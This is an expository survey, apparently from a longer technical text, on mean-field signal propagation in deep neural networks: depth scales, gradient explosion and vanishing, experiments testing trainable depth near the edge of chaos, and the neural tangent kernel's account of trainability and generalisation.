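Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019), in *Stiffness*, explain why this matters. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the loss on two examples, and take a small step of size η against g₁. To first order, the loss on the first example changes by −η g₁·g₁ and the loss on the second by −η g₁·g₂. If g₁·g₂ is positive, learning the first example also lowers the loss on the second. If it is zero, the loss on the second stays the same, and if it is negative, that loss rises.

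Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) show in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* that gradients at different inputs can lose their correlation even when their size stays steady. They studied ReLU networks with σ_w² = 2, where the squared gradient neither shrinks nor grows on average. They assumed that each input activates half of the neurons in every layer and that any two inputs share a quarter of the neurons, as expected if each input activated neurons independently at random. The correlation between the two gradients is then 1/2^L for a neuron L layers below the output. Gradients at neighbouring inputs therefore come to resemble random noise, which undermines methods such as momentum that rely on nearby gradients being similar.

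The same result follows from the covariance recursion. The derivative φ′ of ReLU is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, so E[φ′(u₁) φ′(u₂)] is the fraction of neurons active for both inputs. When that fraction is a quarter, the factor per layer is 2 × 1/4 = 1/2. But Balduzzi and colleagues found that the fraction stays at a quarter only with batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's values across a batch of examples. In plain ReLU networks, the inputs become more alike with depth, so the fraction grows and the factor rises above 1/2.

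Deep in the ordered phase, the later layers represent all inputs in nearly the same way, so a training step that raises the score for "3" on one image also raises it on nearly every other image, including those of a 7. To classify images, a network needs gradients that are similar for similar inputs and different for others.

It is also less clear that a network needs gradients from different examples to agree in order to fit its training data. If all the gradients were at right angles, a step on one example would not worsen the fit to the others, and the network could learn each separately. Fort and colleagues observed something like this late in training, when their networks began to overfit and agreement fell towards zero even between images of the same class. There is a stronger case that agreement matters for performance on new data than for trainability, although Schoenholz and colleagues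 expected consistent gradients across similar examples to be especially important for trainability.

### The 240-layer measurement

Schoenholz and colleagues tested the prediction for squared gradients on untrained networks with 240 layers of 300 neurons each. They fed in MNIST images of handwritten digits and computed the gradients of the cross-entropy loss, which is high when a network assigns a low probability to the correct digit. They recorded the squared length of the weight gradient in every layer for weight variances σ_w² from 1 to 4.

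The squared gradients changed exponentially with depth over many orders of magnitude, shrinking towards the input in the ordered phase and growing in the chaotic phase. The depth scales from exponential fits agreed well with 1/|ln χ_1|, except near the edge of chaos. Schoenholz and colleagues attribute the deviations there mainly to finite size.

Some disagreement near the edge is unsurprising, because a tiny error in the rate per layer makes a large difference to the depth scale there. A factor of 0.999 corresponds to 1,000 layers, and a factor of 0.997 to 333. Chance also has more influence in a network of finite width. Sussillo and Abbott (2014), in *Random Walk Initialization for Training Very Deep Feedforward Networks*, showed that the logarithm of the gradient's length follows a random walk from layer to layer, with a variance proportional to depth divided by width. That ratio is 0.8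 for these networks, and the random walk can easily hide a systematic trend that is nearly zero.

This experiment is a stronger test than the earlier check of ξ_c, which only iterated the infinite-width maps, because it used real images and ordinary backpropagation through networks of moderate width. But it measured the gradients of single inputs, so it supports the prediction for |ξ_∇| and does not test the predicted decay of the covariance.

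### Treating the backward weights as fresh draws

The derivation above assumed that the weights are independent of the error signals they multiply. In a real network they are not, because the error signal δ_i(l+1) contains φ′(h_i(l+1)), and the network computed h_i(l+1) with the same weights W_ij that carry the signal back. Without independence, the average of the product does not split into a product of averages. Schoenholz and colleagues therefore assumed that backpropagation uses a fresh random draw of the weights. Later papers call this the gradient independence assumption.

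*Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (Yang, 2019) proved that this seemingly drastic simplification gives the right answer for wide, fully connected networks, provided that the output layer has its own random weights, with mean zero and independent of all the others. This condition is mild, and an ordinary classifier with a random output layer meets it. The proof covers the recursions for the squared gradient and the covariance, for activation functions whose derivatives grow no faster than a polynomial. *Tensor Programs III* (2020) gives a different proof.

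The assumption can fail if the network simply averages the last layer's neurons instead of giving them random output weights. Yang (2020), in *Tensor Programs II*, works through a small example:

1. All N neurons in the first layer output 1. Random weights W with variance 1/N turn these into pre-activations h with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. The second layer squares each h, and the network outputs the average of the squares. Apart from a factor of 1/N, the derivative of the output with respect to each h is 2h.
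3. Backpropagation multiplies the vector 2h by the transpose Wᵀ. Since h is W times a vector of ones, the result is 2WᵀW times that vector.

The last step reuses the weights W, and each diagonal entry of WᵀW is a sum of N squared weights, which is close to 1. The results therefore have mean 2 and variance 4, which gives a mean square of 8. With freshly drawn weights, the mean would be 0 and the mean square 4. Random output weights remove this difference because they give each squared weight in the sum a random factor with mean zero, so the terms cancel on average.

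The depth scale may still hold when the assumption fails. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Mean field theory for deep dropout networks*, calculated the gradients of a linear network using the same weights in the forward and backward passes. Their loss was the mean square of the entire last layer, so the number of outputs grew with the width and every output error depended on the weights that carried it back. Without dropout, the squared gradient contains an extra factor of 1 + σ_w² + σ_w⁴ + …, with one more term for each layer further back. For σ_w² = 0.5, this factor approaches 2 within a few layers of the output, and each earlier layer then multiplies the squared gradient by χ_1 = 0.5, as the simpler theory predicts. With dropout, Huang and colleagues found a more serious discrepancy, because the covariance of two inputs' gradients followed χ_1 instead of χ_c*.

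Yang's 2019 proof lets the width go to infinity for a fixed number of layers and does not justify letting the depth go to infinity afterwards. It also does not cover batch normalisation, although *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (2019) reports excellent agreement between simulations and calculations that use the assumption. For a network of 240 layers and 300 neurons, the best support for the assumption is the measurement itself, which does not rely on it because ordinary backpropagation reuses the forward weights.

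### What Adam can and cannot repair

If the only problem were that some layers have much smaller gradients than others, one could give each layer its own step size. Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, does this automatically for every parameter. It keeps a running average m of the parameter's gradient and a running average v of its square, and changes the parameter in proportion to m/(√v + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If all the gradients for a parameter become a thousand times smaller, so do m and √v, and the step stays the same as long as ε is negligible.

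Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AdamW through Proximal Methods and Scale-Freeness*, tested this with AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks the weights in a separate step. They trained a 110-layer image classifier with skip connections but no batch normalisation. Multiplying the loss by 10 or 100 hardly affected AdamW's results or its best settings. Ordinary gradient descent with momentum diverged on the same network even at a learning rate of 10⁻¹⁰.

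The constant ε limits this repair. If the gradients in the last layer of the ordered 200-layer erf network are about 10⁻³, those in the first layer are about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. That is well below Adam's usual ε of 10⁻⁸, so the first layer's step is only about 7% of its intended size. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) describes this problem and removes ε by replacing the division with an arctangent function. *Don't be lazy* (2025) instead scales ε with depth and width to match the gradients. According to *How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), updates begin to vanish in large models if all layers share one constant ε.

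Rescaling gradients cannot restore information they have lost. *Loo-P beyond Language* (2026) points out that Adam exactly cancels the effect of a change in depth only if that change multiplies the whole history of gradients by a constant, but in practice the gradient's direction can change too. Multiplying two examples' gradients by the same number leaves the angle between them unchanged. After rescaling, the gradients in the chaotic phase are still almost unrelated, and a network in the ordered phase still responds to nearly all inputs in the same way.

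Exploding gradients can also indicate a difficulty that equal step sizes do not solve. A gradient predicts the effect of a step only while the loss is nearly linear along that step. In the chaotic erf network, 200 layers magnify a small change about 1.8 million times, so the prediction fails for all but tiny changes to the first layer. Adam makes that layer's steps as large as the other layers' steps, but they should be far smaller.

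Philipp and colleagues point out that large derivatives alone do not prove that a network is hard to train. One can rescale the layers of any trainable network so that its derivatives grow exponentially, then undo the effect on training by rescaling the gradients. They therefore measure gradient growth relative to the size of the forward signal. In a chaotic mean-field network, the signal size stays at q*, so the growing gradients do reflect growing sensitivity.

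They tested the consequences on four types of network with 51 layers of weights, using CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. All four types had exploding gradients, despite normalisation layers or an activation function designed to keep the signal steady. They searched for the best step size for each layer separately and found that lower layers needed smaller steps relative to their weights, especially where gradients exploded faster. These tuned step sizes gave lower errors than a single step size for all layers. Even so, the networks with the most gradient growth at the start of training finished with the highest training errors.

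In *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion about the Transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. They attributed its unstable training to layers that amplify small parameter changes into large changes in the output, and found that unequal gradients were not the root cause.

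## The claim that the depth scale limits training, and its tests

Schoenholz and colleagues hypothesized that a random network can learn only if differences between inputs persist to its last layer and usable gradients reach its first. By their analysis, this happens only if the depth L is not much larger than ξ_c. They tested the hypothesis by training networks but did not derive it from the theory.

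### The argument, premise by premise

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Beyond a few ξ_c, a random network's output hardly depends on which input it received.
2. The gradients for different examples then contain no usable difference between them.
3. Training cannot repair this start in a practical number of steps.
4. Therefore L must not be much larger than ξ_c if the network is to learn.

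Mean-field theory supports the first two premises because they are about the network before training. Schoenholz and colleagues assume the third, which is about what happens once training begins, without stating it.

The first two premises fit the ordered phase as written but need rewording for the chaotic phase, where even similar inputs produce very different outputs. The output still depends on the input, but it no longer reflects how similar two inputs were, and the gradients for similar examples have almost nothing in common. Such a network can sometimes still fit its training data.

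The condition is necessary for training but not sufficient. Some statements of the claim are stronger. The abstract of *Deep Information Propagation* describes random networks as trainable "precisely when information can travel through them", and Bukva and colleagues write that networks are trainable if their depth does not exceed the scale set by ξ. In *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains*, Ghavasieh, Vila-Miñana and colleagues (2025) give evidence against these stronger versions. They trained 300-layer tanh networks and found that, at most points on the edge of chaos, the networks trained poorly unless the bias variance was very small. All these networks met the condition, because ξ_c is infinite everywhere on the edge.

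### How a lost difference slows learning

A deep ordered network that has to classify handwritten digits represents all images in nearly the same way at its last layer, so the easiest thing to learn is how common each digit is. Once the network assigns every image a probability of about 10% for each digit, the gradients from the ten classes nearly cancel. Further progress depends on the small differences that remain between the images' representations.

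The distance between the two signals shrinks more slowly than the gap 1 − c between their correlation and 1, because the distance is proportional to the square root of the gap. After 6ξ_c layers, the gap has fallen to 0.25% of its initial value, but the distance has fallen only to 5%. Single-precision arithmetic can resolve relative differences of about 10⁻⁷, and the distance does not become that small until roughly 32ξ_c, so rounding does not explain why training fails at a much smaller depth, if it does.

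A more likely reason is that learning becomes slow. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) makes this precise. For a network with one output, the NTK is a matrix with an entry for every pair of training inputs. Each entry is the inner product of the output's gradients at the two inputs, with respect to all weights and biases. It determines how much a training step on one input changes the output for the other.

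Suppose the kernel for two inputs has 1 in both diagonal entries and k in the other two. If gradient descent minimises the squared error, the sum of the two errors shrinks at a rate proportional to 1 + k, and their difference at a rate proportional to 1 − k. To give the two inputs different labels, the network has to reduce that difference, which takes a number of steps proportional to 1/(1 − k). In an ordered network, 1 − k falls roughly as e^(−L/ξ_c), apart from a factor that changes more slowly with depth. The number of steps therefore grows roughly as e^(L/ξ_c).

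Combette and colleagues proved that the kernel becomes exactly proportional to the matrix of output correlations at the point (σ_w², σ_b²) = (1, 0), where the edge of chaos for tanh begins. Their result takes the width to infinity first and then the depth. In this limit, the correlations determine which differences between inputs the network learns quickly and which it learns slowly.

In the standard infinite-width limit, the kernel stays fixed during training, so training cannot improve a poor initial kernel and the third premise holds automatically. The depth limit still depends on training time. If the number of steps needed grows as e^(L/ξ_c), training ten times as long allows about 2.3ξ_c more layers, since ln 10 is about 2.3.

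### The original experiment

Schoenholz and colleagues trained fully connected networks with 10 to 300 layers, varying σ_w² from 1 to 4 and keeping σ_b² at 0.05. For tanh with this bias variance, the edge of chaos is at σ_w² = 1.76, so the range covers both phases.

They trained networks on two datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, using stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and RMSProp. SGD computes each step from a small random batch of examples. RMSProp also divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, much as Adam does. To choose the learning rate, which sets the step size, they tried values from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻² in factors of ten and settled on 10⁻³ for SGD in networks of up to about 200 layers, 10⁻⁴ for SGD in deeper networks, and 10⁻⁵ for RMSProp.

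The main results come from four sets of runs:

| Data | Method | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | SGD | 200 |
| CIFAR-10 | SGD | 2,000 |
| MNIST | SGD | 14,000 |
| MNIST | RMSProp | 300 |

For each set, Schoenholz and colleagues drew a chart with σ_w² along one axis and depth along the other, and coloured it by accuracy on the training data. On the chart for 200 steps they overlaid the curves ξ_c, 2ξ_c and so on up to 6ξ_c. Networks appeared to be trainable when

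L ≲ 6ξ_c.

"Deep Information Propagation" doesn't explain the factor of six, but says it would be interesting to understand. It also calls 6ξ_c "twice the predicted depth scale", which must be a slip. The paper draws the same curve on the other three charts, finds no obvious dependence on the dataset, the training time or the method, and concludes from this that the limit is universal. Networks near the edge of chaos also seemed to learn faster than those further away.

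The calculation of ξ_c uses no images or training, yet it correctly predicted which weight variances allow the deepest networks to train and that the trainable depth decreases on either side of them. The RMSProp runs are especially informative because RMSProp largely removes differences in gradient size between layers. If unequal gradients were the whole problem, it should have raised the depth limit a great deal.

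The learning rate depended on the depth and the method but not on σ_w². Chaotic networks have exploding gradients, so an SGD learning rate that suits a network at the edge of chaos can be far too large for a chaotic network of the same depth. Some of the SGD failures on the chaotic side may therefore be due to a poor learning rate rather than lost information. A search over learning rates at each σ_w² would have separated the two causes.

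Depth also affects the best learning rate. Huang and colleagues trained networks of 50 to 400 layers at χ_1 = 1 on CIFAR-10 and counted the steps until accuracy on new images reached 25%. When they plotted the number of steps against the learning rate times the depth, the results for all depths fell on a single curve. The best learning rate is therefore inversely proportional to depth, at least early in training. Schoenholz and colleagues used the same SGD learning rate, 10⁻³, for networks of 10 to about 200 layers, so the product of rate and depth varied by a factor of about twenty.

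### A rerun that gave a different rule

Huang and colleagues also repeated the original experiment, with depths from 10 to 250 layers and the same ranges for the two variances. They compared the results with 6ξ_c, 12ξ_c and 12 times the gradient depth scale |ξ_∇|.

Their first run used SGD with the original learning rates for 2,000 steps on MNIST. Many networks deeper than 6ξ_c learned, and 12|ξ_∇| described the boundary better. Their second run used RMSProp, again with the original rate, but for 1,000 steps instead of 300. On the ordered side, 12ξ_c and 12|ξ_∇| are the same and both fitted. On the chaotic side, 12ξ_c was too high while 12|ξ_∇| still fitted well. Further runs with orthogonal weights, which act as scaled rotations, and with CIFAR-10 led them to the same rule for networks without dropout:

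L ≤ 12|ξ_∇|.

This replaces both the depth scale and the multiple. If |ξ_∇| is the right scale in the chaotic phase, the growth of very small differences between inputs may limit training there more than the loss of similarity does. The SGD runs are not enough to establish this, because exploding gradients and an unsuitable learning rate would also produce a boundary that follows |ξ_∇|. The RMSProp run is better evidence, but it uses equal step sizes across layers, and a chaotic network needs much smaller steps in its early layers.

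The two rules can be compared for the erf networks from the earlier sections, again with σ_b² = 0.05:

| σ_w² | Phase | 6ξ_c | 12\|ξ_∇\| | 12ξ_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | ordered | 42 | 84 | 84 |
| 1.5 | chaotic | about 190 | about 350 | about 390 |
| 2.0 | chaotic | 61 | 83 | 122 |
| 3.0 | chaotic | 39 | 40 | 78 |

At σ_w² = 1.0, the original rule allows 42 layers and the new one allows 84. At σ_w² = 2.0 the limits are 61 and 83, and at σ_w² = 3.0 the two limits are almost the same. The rules differ mainly in the ordered phase and near the edge. For tanh, which is close to erf(0.886x), the same pattern occurs at somewhat larger weight variances, and the two rules should give the same limit near σ_w² = 4, at the end of the range both groups tested.

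This helps explain how both groups could report a good fit. Far into the chaotic phase, 6ξ_c and 12|ξ_∇| give almost the same limit, and only 12ξ_c is clearly too high. If Huang and colleagues are right about the ordered phase, no single multiple of ξ_c fits both phases, because the multiple would have to be about 12 in the ordered phase and about 6 far into the chaotic phase.

Training time may account for part of the disagreement. Huang and colleagues point out that 6ξ_c was already too low in two of the original charts, those for the two longest of the four runs (2,000 steps on CIFAR-10 and 14,000 steps on MNIST). By the estimate from the fixed kernel, increasing the number of steps from 200 to 2,000 should raise the multiple of ξ_c in the ordered phase from 6 to about 8.3, and 14,000 steps should raise it to about 10.2. The estimate is crude, but the change is in the right direction.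 The RMSProp comparison therefore changed both the formula and the number of steps. More than tripling the steps should add only about 1.2ξ_c, so it probably does not explain the whole change from 6 to 12.

### A third attempt and what a fitted multiple means

Erdmenger and colleagues ran a smaller test as part of their work on relative entropy. They trained tanh networks, mostly 784 neurons wide, on MNIST for 15 epochs (passes through the training data) and overlaid ξ_c, πξ_c and 2πξ_c on a chart of accuracy.

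The greatest trainable depth again fell off on both sides of the edge, but the boundary did not follow ξ_c. Erdmenger and colleagues describe it as some function of ξ_c that also depends on σ_w², and suspect that finite width is responsible. They call the experiment a sanity check because they lacked the computing resources for a more thorough one. They write that networks deeper than the correlation length are not trainable, but their chart includes a curve at more than six times that length.

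The multiple 2π is close to 6, and no derivation leads to either number. All three groups found their multiples by drawing curves over a chart of accuracies and judging which looked best.

The theory predicts how the greatest trainable depth changes with σ_w², but the multiple of ξ_c is chosen to fit the experiment. Only agreement on how the depth changes with σ_w² can therefore count as evidence for the theory. If 6ξ_c fits at σ_w² = 1.2, for example, the same multiple has to give the greatest trainable depth at 1.5 or 3.

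The experiments support the prediction that trainable depth peaks near the edge of chaos and declines on both sides, but they disagree on the details. Schoenholz and colleagues found that a constant multiple of ξ_c was adequate, Huang and colleagues preferred |ξ_∇|, and Erdmenger and colleagues found that the multiple varied with σ_w². Both depth scales become infinite at the edge, so the peak does not favour one over the other. It would be best to compare them in the chaotic phase, where they differ, and this would require tuning the learning rate separately for each network.

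The fitted multiple also depends on everything about training that the theory leaves out, such as the number of steps, the learning rate and the accuracy that counts as success. A practitioner can use 6ξ_c as a rough guide for conditions like those of the original experiment, but it isn't a mathematical bound, because deeper networks may train if given more steps. The phrase "not much larger than ξ_c" is safer, but it is so vague that a single trained network could hardly refute it. The hypothesis would be easier to test if it predicted how the number of training steps needed grows with L/ξ_c.

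### Can training repair the start?

To preserve a difference between two inputs, training would have to change the weights surprisingly little.

In the ordered erf network with σ_w² = 1.0 and 300 neurons per layer, each layer shrinks a small difference between two inputs to √0.868, or about 93%, of its length. This can be stopped by adding a second matrix to the weight matrix W that acts only on this one difference and makes the result 7.3% longer. Measured by the square root of the sum of squared entries, the added matrix has size 0.073 and W has size √300, or about 17.3, so the change is only 0.4% of W. A classifier needs to preserve many differences, but even fifty such changes at right angles to each other would amount to 3% of W.

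A slight change to every layer would therefore be enough, but gradient descent has to find it. Training never makes such changes in the infinite-width limit with a fixed kernel. It can make them in a network with a few hundred neurons per layer, so the third premise is less secure there. Whether it makes them fast enough depends on the gradients, which are small in the early layers of an ordered network.

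*Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2018) studies a much simpler model, a network with one neuron per layer and no activation function. Its output is the input times the product w₁w₂…w_k of all the weights, so the derivative with respect to one weight contains the product of all the others. With 50 weights of 0.5, this product is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, and gradient descent barely changes the weights. The paper proves that the time to converge can grow exponentially with depth, and its experiments suggest that the same can happen in some wider linear networks.

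This supports the third premise only in a special case. The same paper cites an earlier proof that gradient descent on a similar problem converges in polynomial time, given certain assumptions about the starting weights. A linear network with one neuron per layer also has no similarity between inputs to lose, and its difficulty comes entirely from the size of the gradients, which methods such as RMSProp can partly correct.

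### How training moves a network between the phases

*Edge of chaos as a guiding principle for modern neural network training* (2021) tracked a simple feedforward network that started in the ordered phase. SGD with momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one, pushed the network towards the chaotic phase. This helps an ordered network, because ξ_c grows as the network approaches the edge. The network continued to move in that direction with further training, and keeping it at the edge required a specific strength of regularisation, a penalty that restrains the weights. The networks kept at the edge performed best on new data.

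*Critical dynamics governs deep learning* (Vock and Meisel, 2025) measured the drift differently. It took the largest factor by which a network stretches any small change to its input, and divided the logarithm of that factor by the number of layers. The result, λ_0, is positive if the most strongly stretched change grows through the network, and negative if even that change shrinks. λ_0 is related to χ_1 but not equivalent, because χ_1 averages over all directions.

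Vock and Meisel trained fully connected networks on MNIST from four common random initializations. With the usual cross-entropy loss, λ_0 was positive during training for all four. They then added a penalty proportional to the squared distance of λ_0 from a target value. When the target was zero, λ_0 stayed near zero and the networks reached higher accuracy on new images, with the best results from a modest penalty.

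Vock and Meisel (2026) also tried a different method, with a less favourable result, in *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks*. They trained tanh networks with nine hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each, and SGD again drove λ_0 upwards. After each SGD step, they applied a local rule that weakened some incoming weights of neurons whose output varied strongly between images, and strengthened some incoming weights of neurons whose output varied little. A strong enough version of the rule kept λ_0 near zero throughout training, but accuracy fell as the rule became stronger, and plain SGD gave the best accuracy.

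The difference probably comes from how the methods interfere with learning. The penalty is part of the loss, so gradient descent can balance it against the classification error. The local rule does not use the labels, and Vock and Meisel found that its changes to the weights pointed slightly against those of SGD. Together, the two papers do not show that a network has to stay near the edge to learn. Ghavasieh and colleagues do not expect it to stay there, because a task introduces its own characteristic scales and drives the network away.

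These experiments show that training changes the quantities that mean-field theory calculates at initialization, and that it tends to increase sensitivity. They do not test whether training can make a network learn when it is initially too deep to do so. Nine layers is few compared with up to 300 in the original experiment, and the networks could already learn from their random initializations. A direct test would train an ordered network with a depth of, say, 15ξ_c for a very long time and record the correlations between its inputs at each layer. If the correlations in the last layer moved away from 1 before the accuracy rose, training would have corrected the initialization.

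Vock and Meisel come closer to testing the third premise in an experiment on continual learning, where a network learns one task after another. They built 2,000 tasks from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On each task, the network trained for 250 epochs to distinguish two kinds of object. With ordinary backpropagation, the network became worse at learning new tasks, and λ_0 rose strongly. Penalising the rise in λ_0 prevented the loss of performance.

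Each new task starts from the weights left by the previous tasks. The experiment therefore shows a network in a highly sensitive state that gradient descent did not correct, even with 250 epochs per task. Controlling λ_0 also restored performance, so the link between λ_0 and performance is more than a correlation. But the starting weights came from long training and were no longer independent, so the result does not transfer directly to a random network in the chaotic phase.

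Vock and Meisel also examined 80 trained image classifiers from a public library. All had positive λ_0, and those with λ_0 closer to zero tended to be more accurate. This is weaker evidence about the depth limit because it concerns networks that were already trained and their accuracy on new images, and because nearly all the modern designs among them contain components that change how signals travel. Dividing by the number of modules also brings λ_0 closer to zero in deeper networks, although Vock and Meisel found a correlation with accuracy without this division too.

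### A network that starts with identical features

In *Beyond Signal Propagation*, Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2020) asked how poor a network's initial weights can be if training is still to succeed. They built ConstNet, an image classifier in which almost all weights start at zero. Skip connections add the input of each zero-weight layer to its output, so the signal initially passes through unchanged. All the features in a layer (the quantities its neurons compute from the image) are also identical at this point.

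If every calculation is exactly repeatable, identical features receive identical updates, so they stay identical. Under this condition, ConstNet reached only 24.8% accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images. Graphics processors normally add numbers in a slightly variable order, which causes tiny rounding differences. With these differences as the only source of randomness, ConstNet reached 95.4%, the same as with ordinary random weights. A comparable standard network reached 95.8%.

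Training repaired ConstNet's start, which had almost no variety in it, but this does not contradict the third premise, because ConstNet begins with a different defect from that of a network deep in the ordered phase. In ConstNet, different neurons respond identically to the same image, but different images still produce different signals, and the network preserves the angles between them at any depth. In the ordered phase, each neuron responds in nearly the same way to every image, although responses differ between neurons. ConstNet therefore satisfies Schoenholz and colleagues' condition, and its success is not evidence against that condition.

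It does show that a degenerate start does not necessarily persist. The state with identical features is unstable under training, so rounding differences are enough to end it. However, training from this state usually lagged a few epochs behind training from a random start, failed at high learning rates, and on some hardware stayed at 10% accuracy for an unpredictable number of epochs before improving.

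Blumenfeld and colleagues then built a second network, LeakyNet, in which they could make this repair harder. It has no skip connections, and its weights are set so that successive layers undo each other's nonlinearity and the signal again passes through unchanged. Each of 13 layers could be initialized either to pass every feature on separately or to replace all of them with their average. Both choices give the same result as long as the features are identical, but once rounding makes the features slightly different, an averaging layer removes the difference.

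| Averaging layers out of 13 | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| 0 | 94.1% |
| 3 | 93.5% |
| 5 | 87.9% |
| 7 | 44.9% |
| 13 | 29.8% |

Information about the images could travel through all these networks at the start, yet those with many averaging layers failed. Training could separate the nearly identical features only where the small differences between them survived the layers. The same reasoning applies to a deep ordered network, whose layers shrink the differences between images that gradient descent would have to amplify. In the ordered network the differences shrink gradually, by a factor that depends on χ_1, so the greatest depth at which training can still succeed depends on how small a difference gradient descent can use and how many steps it runs.

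## Fitting the training data and generalising fail at different depths

The 2016 charts show accuracy only on the training data, not whether a network that learned its training images could also classify new ones. Xiao and colleagues, who include Schoenholz, calculated the two abilities separately for very wide networks. They found that on the ordered side of the edge of chaos, a deep network takes too long to fit its training data, although what it would learn carries over to new data. On the chaotic side, a network can fit its training data at any depth, but when it is deep it can only guess on new data.

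### The neural tangent kernel, layer by layer

The calculation uses the neural tangent kernel, the matrix Θ of inner products between gradients. In *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved that at infinite width this matrix does not depend on the particular random initial weights and stays constant during training. The loss of a neural network is normally far from convex, but *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) explains that training with a constant kernel amounts to a convex problem.

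Jacot and his coauthors also showed how to compute the kernel one layer at a time. Let Θ_aa be the entry for an input with itself and Θ_ab the entry for two different inputs. If all inputs start with signal size q*, one more layer changes the entries as follows:

Θ_aa → q* + χ_1 Θ_aa,

Θ_ab → q* c + s Θ_ab.

Here c is the correlation of the two inputs in the new layer, and s is the slope of the correlation map at their correlation in the previous layer. The first term on the right comes from the new layer's weights and biases. The second comes from all the earlier layers. Its factors also appear in backpropagation, where χ_1 multiplies the squared gradient and s multiplies the covariance of two gradients.

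### Eigenvalues and the speed of learning

Suppose gradient descent with learning rate η minimises the squared error on m training examples. Each step multiplies the list of m errors by the matrix I − ηΘ, where I is the identity matrix. An eigenvector of Θ with eigenvalue λ is a pattern of errors across the examples that each step multiplies by 1 − ηλ, so patterns with large eigenvalues disappear quickly. The smallest eigenvalue determines how fast training converges, as *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel in the Large Depth* (2019) notes.

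A higher learning rate speeds up every pattern, but only up to a point. If ηλ exceeds 2 for the largest eigenvalue, 1 − ηλ is below −1 and that pattern grows with every step. The highest stable rate is therefore 2/λ_max. At any fixed fraction of this rate, the number of steps for the slowest pattern is proportional to the condition number,

κ = λ_max/λ_min.

Xiao and colleagues use κ to measure trainability. When κ is close to 1, the network learns all patterns at about the same speed, and when κ is a million, the slowest pattern takes about a million times as long to learn as the fastest.

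In a very deep network the entries Θ_ab are nearly the same for all pairs, so the eigenvalues have a simple form. One is Θ_aa + (m − 1)Θ_ab, for the pattern in which all examples have the same error. The other m − 1 are Θ_aa − Θ_ab, for the patterns that distinguish examples from one another. With real data these m − 1 eigenvalues spread out somewhat. Xiao and colleagues use a typical one in place of the smallest when computing κ, so the slowest patterns take longer to learn than their κ suggests.

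### Predictions on new inputs

The kernel also determines what a fully trained network predicts for an input it has never seen. Averaged over random starts, the prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. The weights are a row of the matrix

P = Θ_test,train (Θ_train,train)⁻¹,

which Xiao and colleagues call the mean predictor. The first factor contains the kernel entries between new and training inputs, and the second is the inverse of the kernel on the training inputs.

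If a new input has the same kernel entry with every training input, every training label gets the same weight in the prediction. With equally many labels of +1 and −1, the prediction is then zero for any such input. A network can generalise only if the weights on the labels depend on the input.

A single network's output also contains a random part from its initial weights. When P is close to zero, training changes the outputs for the training inputs but leaves the outputs for other inputs close to their random initial values.

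### An analogy with a simpler kernel

Xiao and colleagues illustrate both kinds of failure with the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, a standard measure of similarity that involves no neural network:

K(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/h).

The bandwidth h determines how far apart two inputs can be and still count as similar. Letting h grow as 2^L imitates the ordered phase. The similarity of every pair then approaches 1, and the condition number κ doubles each time L increases by one. For two inputs at distance 1, κ is about 2,000 at L = 10. Learning to tell the inputs apart is slow, but nearby inputs remain slightly more similar than distant ones, so a fully trained model can still interpolate between its training examples.

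Letting h shrink as 1/L imitates the chaotic phase. Every input is then similar only to itself. At L = 10 the same two inputs give κ ≈ 1.0001, so the model learns both labels equally fast and without interference. But if a new input lies at a squared distance of 0.5 from an example with label 1, that example contributes only e⁻⁵, or about 0.007, to the prediction. Xiao and colleagues compare deep chaotic networks to hash functions, which assign unrelated outputs to similar inputs.

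For tanh and erf networks, they derive the following behaviour at large depth:

| Phase | Condition number | Highest learning rate | Predictions on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordered | grows like m/(L χ_1^L) | constant | keep a finite size |
| edge of chaos | tends to (m + 2)/2 | falls like 1/L | fade like 1/L |
| chaotic | tends to 1 | falls like 1/χ_1^L | fade like L (χ_c*/χ_1)^L |

### Ordered networks learn too slowly

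In the ordered phase, Θ_aa and Θ_ab both approach q*/(1 − χ_1), and the network can distinguish examples only by the difference between Θ_aa and Θ_ab. Each layer adds a term to this difference in proportion to the gap 1 − c at that layer. At layer k the gap has shrunk to about χ_1^k of its initial value, and the remaining L − k layers multiply the new term by χ_1^(L−k). Each layer therefore contributes about χ_1^L, for a total of about L χ_1^L over L layers.

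The largest eigenvalue stays near m q*/(1 − χ_1), so the condition number grows like m/(L χ_1^L). Apart from the factor L, this growth is exponential in depth with scale −1/ln χ_1, which equals ξ_c in this phase. In the erf network with σ_w² = 1.0, going from 50 to 100 layers multiplies the condition number, and therefore the training time, by about 600.

The differences between new inputs and training inputs shrink by the same factor L χ_1^L. The mean predictor P multiplies these differences by the inverse of equally small ones, so the factor cancels and P approaches a limit that still depends on the inputs. Xiao and colleagues conclude that ordered networks should generalise whenever they can be trained. Their derivation assumes that the matrix of remaining differences is invertible and that training runs to the end, which takes exponentially long in a deep ordered network.

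A single pattern, the one in which all errors are equal, makes the condition number so large and forces gradient descent to use a low learning rate. The patterns that matter for classification all have tiny eigenvalues of about the same order, so a method that dealt with the shared error separately could use a much higher rate for the rest. This may be why Philipp (2021), in *The Nonlinearity Coefficient*, was able to train even strongly ordered networks with modified methods and enough numerical precision.

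### Chaotic networks memorise

In the chaotic phase, Θ_aa grows without limit,

Θ_aa = q* (χ_1^L − 1)/(χ_1 − 1),

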